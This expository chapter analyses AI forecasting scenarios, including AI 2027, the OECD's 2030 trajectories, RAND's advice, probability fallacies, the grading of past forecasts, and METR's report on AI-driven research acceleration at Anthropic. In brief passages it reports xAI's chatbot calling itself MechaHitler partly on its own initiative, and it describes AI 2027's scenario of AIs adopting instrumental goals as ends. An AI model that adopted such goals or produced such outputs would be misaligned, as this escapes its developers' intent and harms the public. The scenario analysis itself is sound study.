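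Lifland and colleagues were surprised and somewhat encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates. But the same people chose the settings for each method, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had produced it.

They also added training runs, which the original calculation had left out when it went from superintelligent researcher to superintelligence in about eight weeks. Better algorithms make a model more capable only after the company has trained a model with them, and training takes time, so simulating the runs makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. The team's dates have moved both earlier and later since 2025, and AI Futures Project announced in the title of its November 2026 update that the intelligence explosion looked likely for 2027 after all.

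### What detail gains and what it costs

A detailed scenario can help readers find contradictions that they would miss in a vague one. Kokotajlo noticed that many people who expected advanced AI to be at least 20 years away had read his 2021 story and found it about right. He asked them to name an ability that AI would need to speed up its own research and that the story didn't already include, at least in a weak form. Anyone who can't name one has to change either their view of the story or their estimate of when advanced AI will arrive.

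The same thing happened with the timelines forecast itself. One part assumed that time horizons would double every 3 months at a certain stage, but titotal calculated that the forecast's accelerating curve would have brought the doubling time down to 1.2 months by then. Nobody could have caught this inconsistency if the forecast had been only that progress would be fast.

A critic of a detailed scenario can also say exactly where it goes wrong. One reader of *AI 2027* found Agent-1's abilities quite plausible but predicted that the training described for Agent-2 would not produce Agent-2's abilities. This objection is much more useful than "2027 is too soon", because people can check it once a system has been trained that way. In the comments on the scenario, a reader and one of its authors compared their figures for Nvidia's next generation of chips. Both expected about twice the performance,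 so they could rule that out as a source of disagreement.

Every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, so a long chain of individually likely steps can have a very low probability. *AI 2027* describes one of many futures its authors considered possible. They chose 2027 as the single most likely year, but their median dates were later.

Uncertain details matter less when the rest of the story doesn't depend on them. For example, the story's progress multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they put little effort into that number, because events would go much the same way if it levelled off at 1,000. A reader can't ignore the 5-year gap between a median and a top researcher as easily, because the 19 years, the value of r and much of the speed of events in 2027 depend on it.

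## Comparing and ranking several scenarios

Forecasters often write several scenarios that start from the same present conditions and differ in a few assumptions, because a government that prepares for only one detailed scenario may be unprepared for any other.

Forecasters first list their uncertain assumptions and keep the ones that would change the outcome most. They give each assumption two or three possible values and treat every combination of values as a candidate scenario. They then discard the combinations whose values can't all be true together.

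Five assumptions with three values each produce 3^5 = 243 combinations, so most forecasters settle for fewer scenarios. CFG, a think tank in Brussels, places its five AI scenarios on one axis for the speed of AI progress and another for how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), compares its scenarios on six measures, including capability, job displacement, security and cooperation.

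### A set built from two assumptions

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 wants a set of scenarios for the end of 2030 that differ in two assumptions. The first is whether growth in training compute continues at about fourfold a year, falls to twofold because power and chips run short, or stops because investors lose confidence. The second is whether AI leaves the pace of algorithmic research unchanged or triples it.

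One of the six combinations looks inconsistent, because investors would be unlikely to lose confidence and stop paying for chips if AI tripled the pace of research. The forecaster therefore discards that combination. This decision depends on the reason given for the lack of growth. If a blockade of Taiwan had cut off the chip supply, AI could still triple the pace of research, and the forecaster would keep the combination.

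The forecaster can work out the gain in effective compute for the other five by adding orders of magnitude. Fourfold growth for four years contributes 2.4 and twofold growth 1.2. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year without help from AI, it contributes 1.9, and three times the pace of research raises this to 5.7. (That is generous, because improvements get harder to find.)

The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration. The chance of fourfold growth is 50%, of twofold growth 35%, and of no growth 15%. The chance that AI triples the pace of research is 40% with fourfold growth and 20% with twofold growth.

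| Scenario | Compute growth per year | Does AI triple the pace of research? | Gain in effective compute (orders of magnitude) | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 4 times | No | 4.3 | 30% |
| Slow climb | 2 times | No | 3.1 | 28% |
| Runaway research | 4 times | Yes | 8.1 | 20% |
| Bust | None | No | 1.9 | 15% |
| Thrifty research | 2 times | Yes | 6.9 | 7% |

Steady growth is the most likely scenario, but there is a 70% chance that something else happens.

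### Three rankings of the same set

A planner may care more about which scenario would do the most damage, or which one nobody has prepared for, than about which is most likely. The next table adds invented scores for damage and preparedness, with each scenario's rank in brackets.

| Scenario | Probability | Harm to an unprepared government, out of 100 | Share of preparations already made |
|---|---|---|---|
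| Steady growth | 30% (1st) | 40 (3rd) | 60% (4th) |
| Slow climb | 28% (2nd) | 10 (5th) | 80% (5th) |
| Runaway research | 20% (3rd) | 100 (1st) | 20% (2nd) |
| Bust | 15% (4th) | 25 (4th) | 10% (1st) |
| Thrifty research | 7% (5th) | 70 (2nd) | 30% (3rd) |

Each ranking has a different scenario at the top. Likelihood is the right guide for decisions that are easy to correct, such as how much a ministry should budget for AI software next year. Consequence matters more for deciding what to insure against or watch for, since a rare disaster can do more harm than a common nuisance. A planner with a month to spare should look at preparation, because the first month of work on a neglected problem usually achieves more than the tenth on a familiar one. In this example, nobody has thought about what happens to the banks if data-centre loans go bad.

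Each ranking can mislead when used alone. The bust ranks first for lack of preparation but would do only a quarter as much harm as runaway research. One way to combine the three rankings is to multiply each scenario's probability by its harm and by the share of preparations still missing. Runaway research then scores 16 (0.20 × 100 × 0.80), steady growth 4.8, thrifty research and the bust about 3.4 each, and the slow climb 0.6.

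### The OECD's scenarios for 2030

The best-known official set of scenarios comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four, based on information up to October 2025, and illustrates each with the best AI system's 50% time horizon on software tasks.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Growth in task length | Software task in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
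|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Current methods reach their limits and nothing replaces them | Stops at twice the 2025 level | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | The easy gains are gone, and investment brings lower returns | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Larger training runs or new ideas keep paying off | Doublings continue at the current rate | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
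| Progress accelerates | Scaling, breakthroughs and AI's own help with research combine | Each doubling takes 10% less time | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

The "days" here appear to be 24-hour days. The first row implies a task length of about 2 hours in 2025. Eight doublings at seven months each, the pace that Hobbs and colleagues give for software, raise this to 512 hours by mid-2030, or about 21 days around the clock. If so, the 24 days equal more than 14 working weeks, whereas the scenario's description refers to tasks that take a person roughly a month.

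The acceleration rule is the one that drew much criticism in the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*. With a first doubling of seven months, it makes the task length infinite after 70 months, in the second half of 2031. The OECD's scenario ends about a year before that.

Hobbs and colleagues also score each scenario on nine abilities, from language to robotics, using a scale on which 5 means human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress continues, the scores rise to 3 or 4. If it accelerates, they reach 5 for everything except physical manipulation and robotic intelligence, which reach 4.

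In the four main scenarios, abilities keep improving at roughly their current rates relative to one another. Eight variants relax this assumption. In "Forgetful AI", for example, systems improve at planning and creative work but still fail at tasks that require them to learn something lasting after training.

The researchers assign no probabilities to the scenarios because they consider the evidence too weak to do so or to rule any scenario out. They asked nine experts what they expected, and the answers fell within the "slows" and "continues" scenarios, though all nine thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. A government can use the four scenarios to test a policy, but it has to supply its own probabilities before it can rank them by likelihood.

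Each scenario in the set could have several causes, which makes the set less useful for planning. Progress might stall because of a technical limit, a collapse in investment, public caution or government policy. A finance ministry would respond very differently to a collapse in investment than to a technical limit, even though AI systems would be equally capable in both cases.

According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the scenarios contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of the evidence on advanced AI. Members of that report's writing team also contributed to the OECD paper, and Bengio was one of the nine experts. If both documents describe the same range of futures, they are therefore not independent evidence for it.

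Other forecasters disagree about whether to include a stall among the scenarios. One of GO-Science's key findings is that AI's capabilities will continue to increase. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) described one future of exponential growth and another in which progress levels off within a year or two. He considered neither extreme likely but thought it would be a mistake to rule out either.

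Carlini's argument for the plateau compares AI with the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget rose tenfold in three years and fourfold in the next four, then halved and never recovered. Someone extending the early trend would have expected a base on the moon. As a sign of the exponential future, Carlini suggested looking within a year or two for a method of training new models on the outputs of current ones. He noted that reinforcement learning had already come very close to this.

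### RAND's advice on using forecasts

If nobody can give reliable probabilities, what should a planner do with a set of scenarios? Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, advise planners to treat forecasts as tools for structuring scenarios and not as point estimates. Their report comes from RAND, an American research organisation that has long advised the military. (RAND discloses that language models did most of the drafting, with people directing and checking the work.)

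Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan and for another attack like 9/11 without first agreeing on how likely each is, because either would be terrible, even if it is unlikely. Sarma and colleagues want governments to choose AI scenarios in the same way, looking for plausible ones that would have serious consequences and that they aren't adequately prepared for.

In the invented example, runaway research had a combined score of 16, and steady growth came second with 4.8. If the other scores stay the same, runaway research remains first until its probability falls below 6%. Two planners who put it at 10% and 40% would therefore both prepare for it first, while a planner who puts it at 1% would start with steady growth. Calling a scenario "plausible" leaves a threshold like this one unstated, and without a rough probability any sufficiently terrible story would go to the top of the list.

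Sarma and colleagues think trends in compute are useful for forecasting, and they recommend choosing in advance which observations should make planners revise their assumptions. For instance, planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI systems complete weeks-long software projects on their own or automate more than half of AI research.

Such revisions can become necessary quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. That is already longer than the 2030 figure in the OECD's scenario where progress stalls, which the OECD published two months later. Progress could still stall, but only at a higher level than that scenario describes.

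The RAND report doesn't fully follow its own advice, since it mostly assumes that investment and improvement continue. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that a long stagnation is plausible and would change the outlook substantially, but they don't develop that scenario.

They also point out that a decision-maker who is given a forecast of a 20% chance learns little about whether any particular action would change it. They recommend asking conditional questions instead, such as how a different investment policy or a diplomatic agreement would shift the expected dates.

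### A scenario its writers recommend

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario about such an agreement. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the American and Chinese governments take decisive action that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Kokotajlo explained the four principles of the agreement, called Plan A, in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Governments buy time by preventing AI from rapidly improving itself. Companies make their research public, access to AI spreads widely, and if the deal breaks down, the parties destroy the data centres built after it. Life still changes very fast under the plan, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

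The team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. In a forecast, a low probability would be a reason to choose another central story. For a recommendation, it matters more how much better things would go if people followed it. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with Plan A. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 50% without the plan. An effort that raised the chance of adoption by just one percentage point would then lower the overall risk by

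0.01 × (0.50 − 0.15) = 0.0035

or about a third of a percentage point. That is a large benefit when the harm is a global catastrophe. The result depends heavily on the 50%, and someone who thinks the risk without the plan is 15% would see no benefit of this kind at all.

The story also has to be feasible. One reader of the announcement praised its detail but objected that it seems to assume American political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view by 2028. The reader also thought it left out a likely alternative, in which the American government takes over the AI companies. These objections concern the 5% to 20% and would not show that the plan is bad.

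Recommending a future can also change how likely it is, as the team intends. By the time Kokotajlo discussed Plan A with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt it.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

People who assign their own probabilities to scenarios tend to make at least two mistakes, and psychologists have demonstrated both in experiments.

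In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations in the same year. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

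Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They argued that people commit it because they judge a story by how well it fits together. An invasion of Poland supplies a reason for a suspension of relations that would otherwise seem to come from nowhere. A scenario writer supplies such reasons throughout, so a reader may find the story more probable with each added detail, although its probability can only fall or stay the same.

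Another experiment in the same paper suggests a partial remedy. People estimated what share of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what share had had a heart attack and were also over 55. When the question asked for percentages, 65% of participants gave a higher figure for the combination than for heart attacks alone. When it asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did. A forecaster can similarly imagine 100 possible futures and estimate how many of them include each event.

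Reading several scenarios leads to a different mistake, which the political scientist Philip Tetlock describes in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had experts work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Japan and Canada, including the possible secession of Quebec. Imagining each future in detail made it seem more likely, and the experts raised their probabilities for so many outcomes that the totals came to more than 1, which is impossible for mutually exclusive outcomes.

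The experts who drew on many ideas did this more than those who relied on one big idea, even though they were usually the better forecasters. An open mind helps people think of possibilities, but it can also make them reluctant to call any possibility unlikely.

Suppose a reader gives the OECD's scenarios 20%, 40%, 50% and 30%, in the order of the table. These add up to 140%. Dividing each figure by 1.4 gives 14%, 29%, 36% and 21%, which corrects the total but doesn't show which of the original figures was too high. It also leaves no probability for other outcomes, although Hobbs and colleagues say their scenarios don't cover every possibility. It is better to assign all the probabilities at once, with a share set aside for "something else".

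### How likely is a chain of six steps?

Critics of *AI 2027* and similar stories often say that a long scenario must be improbable because so many things have to go as described. Suppose a story has six steps and each has an 80% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all six happen is

0.8^6 ≈ 0.26

But the 80% figures alone don't determine the answer, because the steps may be linked.

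| How the steps are linked | Chance that all six happen |
|---|---|
| At least one step always fails | 0% |
| The steps are independent | 26% |
| The steps share a cause, as described below | 55% |
| The steps all happen or all fail together | 80% |

The first row is possible because each step fails in 20% of cases. If each of the five steps fails in a different fifth of the cases, no case remains in which all five succeed.

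The third row is closer to most scenarios about AI. Suppose there is a 75% chance that training compute keeps growing quickly. If it does, each step has a 95% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has a 35% chance. Taken by itself, each step still has an 80% chance (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35). The chance of all six is now

0.75 × 0.95^6 + 0.25 × 0.35^6 ≈ 0.55

which is more than twice the result for independent steps.

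The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy" when someone makes an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages. His example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, and he won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that the 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky's criticism is sound. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown unusual strength, so the chance of surviving the fourth should be higher than it looked at the start.

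Yudkowsky adds that people hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and that they forget other routes to the same result. For example, if three independent routes lead to an outcome and each has a 26% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60%.

His reply doesn't work for every long scenario, though. If a forecaster has already estimated each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones happened, it is correct to multiply the estimates. Six such estimates of 80% give 26%, however the steps are linked. Anyone answering the critics then has to show that a particular estimate is too low or that another route leads to the same outcome.

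The critics are right that the complete story of *AI 2027* is unlikely to come true, and its forecasters agree. In the story, the AIs come to treat things that are useful for almost any goal as goals in themselves. Eli Lifland recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team gave this detail a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. He explained that an AI's exact goals are very hard to predict, so any specific prediction is unlikely to be right.

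That does not make the story's broader warning equally unlikely, because the AIs could also become dangerous with other goals. The prediction that AI will soon speed up its own research doesn't depend on the goals in the story. A critic of that prediction has to judge how likely each step leading to it is, such as the arrival of a superhuman coder, if the earlier steps have happened.

### The most likely year and the median

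Forecast dates need as much care as scenarios. The modal date is the single most likely one, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. In a forecast for the arrival of some advanced AI, the two can be far apart.

| Year | Chance of arriving in that period | Chance of having arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 13% | 37% |
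| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 20% | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | |

The modal year, the most likely single year, is 2027. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The median is later because many years follow 2027, each with a smaller probability. Someone with this forecast could honestly set a story in 2027 while believing there is a 76% chance that the event comes later or never.

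*AI 2027* had a smaller gap of this kind, between the year in its story and its team's median forecasts. When drafting began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of AGI, meaning AI about as capable as top human experts, was 2027. It moved to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication, and Lifland's was 2031. The team considered setting the story a year later but decided that the rewriting would take too long and change few of the implications. The most likely single year was still 2027, and a footnote explained the difference.

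When the AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their mistakes. Some articles implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old modal year with the new model's output, which is the date the model gives when every setting has its median value, not a mode or a median. They also attributed that output to Kokotajlo, although the website was using Lifland's settings at the time.

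Kokotajlo's median had indeed moved later, from 2028 to December 2030, or about two and a half years if "2028" means the middle of that year. Measuring from the modal year of 2027 adds another year that doesn't reflect a change of mind. The title gave readers only one year, without a probability. The team wrote to each publication, and the only one that replied denied making a mistake. The team accepts part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new modes very prominently.

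Even a median can be misread if it comes with a condition. Lifland and colleagues assume in their August 2026 dates that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose the median date for an event under that condition is the end of 2028, and there is a 20% chance that governments slow development enough to push the event past that date. The overall chance that it happens by then is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the unconditional median is later.

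## How scenario forecasts have scored

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can get a score the next day. For a yes-or-no question, the usual one is a simpler form of the Brier score that researchers used on multiple-choice answers,

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

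The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

A scenario written as a story doesn't give probabilities for the events it describes. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that chatbots and assistants would merge in 2026, and he could have written the same sentence whether he thought the chance was 90% or 30%. A grader who treats every sentence as a claim of certainty penalizes the writer for confidence he never expressed. Assigning probabilities afterwards is no better, because the grader already knows what happened.

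Graders therefore use substitutes. Some split the scenario into separate claims and count the correct ones, while others measure how far events have progressed along the path it describes. Neither is a proper score. For instance, a writer can raise the count of correct claims by adding claims that everybody already believes.

### Thirty-five claims from Kokotajlo's first story

In 2025 a reader of Kokotajlo's story picked out its meaningful predictions for 2022, 2023 and 2024 and scored each one for correctness and difficulty. Correctness ran from 0 (clearly wrong) through 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) to 2 (clearly right). Difficulty ran from 1 (something people generally knew already) to 5 (a prescient claim with no trend to support it). The scoring took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with a quick search where the reader felt unsure.

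| Year | Clearly right | Ambiguous or partly right | Clearly wrong | Average correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

The averages are calculated from the counts. The grader published a slightly higher overall average, 1.43, and column totals that don't quite match the yearly rows, perhaps because some marks changed.

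Kokotajlo's claims were less accurate the further ahead he looked, with 78% clearly right for the first year and 44% for the third. The grader found his technical claims more accurate than those about society, and thought he had been too cautious about AI's capabilities. Kokotajlo said that he would now put less weight on video games, both as a product feature and as a place to train models. He had also expected the internet to split into ideological territories. One episode in that part of the story, involving Mormons, didn't happen, but he cited Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's launch of Truth Social as signs that he had been partly right.

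The grader multiplied the two marks to get a "smartness score", and Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 out of a possible 10. In an earlier review of famous futurists that used the same scale, Isaac Asimov averaged 2.50, but he had the harder task, because his predictions looked 36 years ahead on average. The score also rewards reckless predictions. A claim of difficulty 5 earns 10 points if it comes true, so a writer who gives it a 35% chance can expect 3.5 points from it, which is more than Kokotajlo's average.

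The grader had no stated connection with Kokotajlo but showed the initial grades to Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*, and changed several afterwards. Lifland didn't check every grade and doesn't endorse them all.

An attempt to hand the work to a language model shows how much depends on judgement. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted 29 predictions where the grader had found 33, and only 23 of the 29 were valid, although two of these were ones the grader had missed. Its correctness marks differed from the grader's by 0.75 on average, on a scale that runs only from 0 to 2. It also marked a prediction about 2030 as though the year were already over. (The model had no access to web search, which the grader sometimes used.)

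### Aschenbrenner's essay after two years

At least three people have graded *Situational Awareness*. Nathan Delisle checked its arithmetic in June 2025, one year after publication. He found the pace of effective compute growth "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend line.

A broader review followed in March 2026. The reviewer had Anthropic's Claude check the essay's main claims and Google's Gemini criticize the results. According to the review, Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was revenue. He had expected AI revenue to reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous figure in March was $60 billion. One reader objected that an error of less than a factor of two isn't bad, especially three months before the deadline. Another complained that the review included little about the race between the United States and China,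 which is central to the essay, and the reviewer added a section on it.

In June 2026 another grader sorted eight predictions into four groups.

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Effective compute grows by about one order of magnitude a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of his projection |
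| Open-source models fade, and secret algorithms protect an American lead | Wrong |
| Models do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027 | Open |
| The American government starts a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion takes place between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Three of the four predictions with a verdict were on track, but the grader had left out two claims that were going badly, one about revenue and the other that people would experience the progress as a shocking leap. Counting both as misses lowers the score from 75% to 50%. An "on track" verdict is itself a forecast, and the same claim could be judged wrong in a year.

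The one "wrong" verdict depends on how one reads the essay. Open-source models from DeepSeek and Qwen were three to six months behind the best private ones in June, so they had not faded. Aschenbrenner could answer that the very best models were still private. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's case for guarding secrets requires it, and promised to reopen the verdict if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations in a row. Stating such conditions in advance is a good practice that few graders follow. The grader also disclosed running a website that tracks these predictions and getting substantial help with the research and drafting from Claude, whose developer is one of the companies whose progress was under review.

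### Measuring the pace of *AI 2027*

A scenario can get the order of events right but the dates wrong, and counting correct claims would score that as a failure. The *AI 2027* team therefore measures how fast events are progressing relative to its scenario. If the scenario has a quantity reaching a certain value after 5.2 months, and it actually takes 8 months, then progress is at 5.2 ÷ 8, or 65%, of the scenario's pace.

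AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) reports roughly the same overall result for 2025, though the individual measures varied widely.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
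| Lead over the nearest rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The best models had scored 72% on SWE-bench Verified when the forecast began, so they made less than a fifth of the expected gain.

The team's averaging method affected the overall result more than most of the individual predictions did. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on pace. Across all 15, the mean pace is 75% and the median is 84%. The team averaged by category instead, because it considers computing power less informative than what models can do with it. This choice is reasonable, but it changes the forecast. The table shows when the scenario's 2027 takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, would begin and end at each pace, counting from April 2025.

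| Way of averaging | Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| By category | 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| Mean of all predictions | 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of all predictions | 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The first row matches the team's own estimate for the takeoff, "late-2027 to mid-2029". The team then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

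METR's time horizons could count as on pace or about a third too slow, depending on the comparison. They grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the team's faulty graph. The speed-up from AI in software research fell behind the scenario, partly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025, when the scenario starts.

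The team judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace. In the story, for example, assistants that order food and manage spreadsheets struggle to find users in 2025, while specialised coding agents begin to change programmers' work. The team admits that describing how companies train models to follow written rules was an easy call, because they already did so at publication. One claim was hard to mark. *AI 2027* predicts that AI models will cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless a user provokes them, but xAI's chatbot then began calling itself MechaHitler, partly because of what users had typed and partly on its own.

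A commenter asked how the team could grade the claim about a 0-to-2-month lead when it hadn't named the leading company. The commenter had also taken "frequently updated" to mean that models train on each week's news, a much stronger claim than the one the team marked as correct. People who write a scenario know what they meant by each phrase, so they find it hard to grade the text as a stranger would.

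### Dates that moved later and then earlier

The team was also revising its forecasts while it graded the scenario. AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model did. By then, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was late 2029.

In April 2026 it moved earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change partly to a new version of METR's time horizons and to results for newer models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. In August AI Futures Project reported that its dates had moved only slightly earlier and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

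On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. They define this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, in August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The November update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

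It is reasonable to revise a forecast, but if a probability is well calibrated, the direction of its next change shouldn't be predictable, because the probability should already reflect any change people can foresee. In 2025 the team moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier, so the revisions show no consistent direction. But such large swings suggest that readers should never have treated any one of these dates as precise.

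### METR's report on Anthropic

The November revision is based largely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute and records of how employees use AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free tokens for the work.

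Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Their main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

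That interval understates how much the analyst's choices matter. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. If the true earlier rate was a quarter higher than the measured one, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to 1.5. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with other developers misleading instead.

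METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more detailed data came in.

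Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a randomised trial that METR ran with early-2025 tools, open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI. And if employees do work 12 times as fast while models improve only twice as fast, most of the extra work isn't making the models improve faster.

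### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence removed. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that even the people who saw the redacted evidence disagreed about what it meant.

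Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

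The argument about risk has some force, but Anthropic also has a strong interest in what the public learns, since it planned to sell shares to the public that same month (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). An earlier case gives more reason for concern. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording was defensible because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but few readers would have guessed 1.97 from it.

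METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Other commentators were less surprised by the findings than METR was. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors), the blogger thezvi points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He thinks anyone who revised their estimate a lot after METR's report had misjudged the earlier evidence. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. thezvi would have liked fewer redactions and wants Congress to ask for the full text.

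### From one acceleration figure to a date

Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimates that AI alone accelerates progress by a factor of 1.7. One way to get this number is to raise a total acceleration of 2 to the power of 0.8, which gives about 1.74. The same calculation gives 1.2 for a total acceleration of 1.3, and 2.4 for a total of 3. For the 1.4 figure that covers all developers, it gives 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range.

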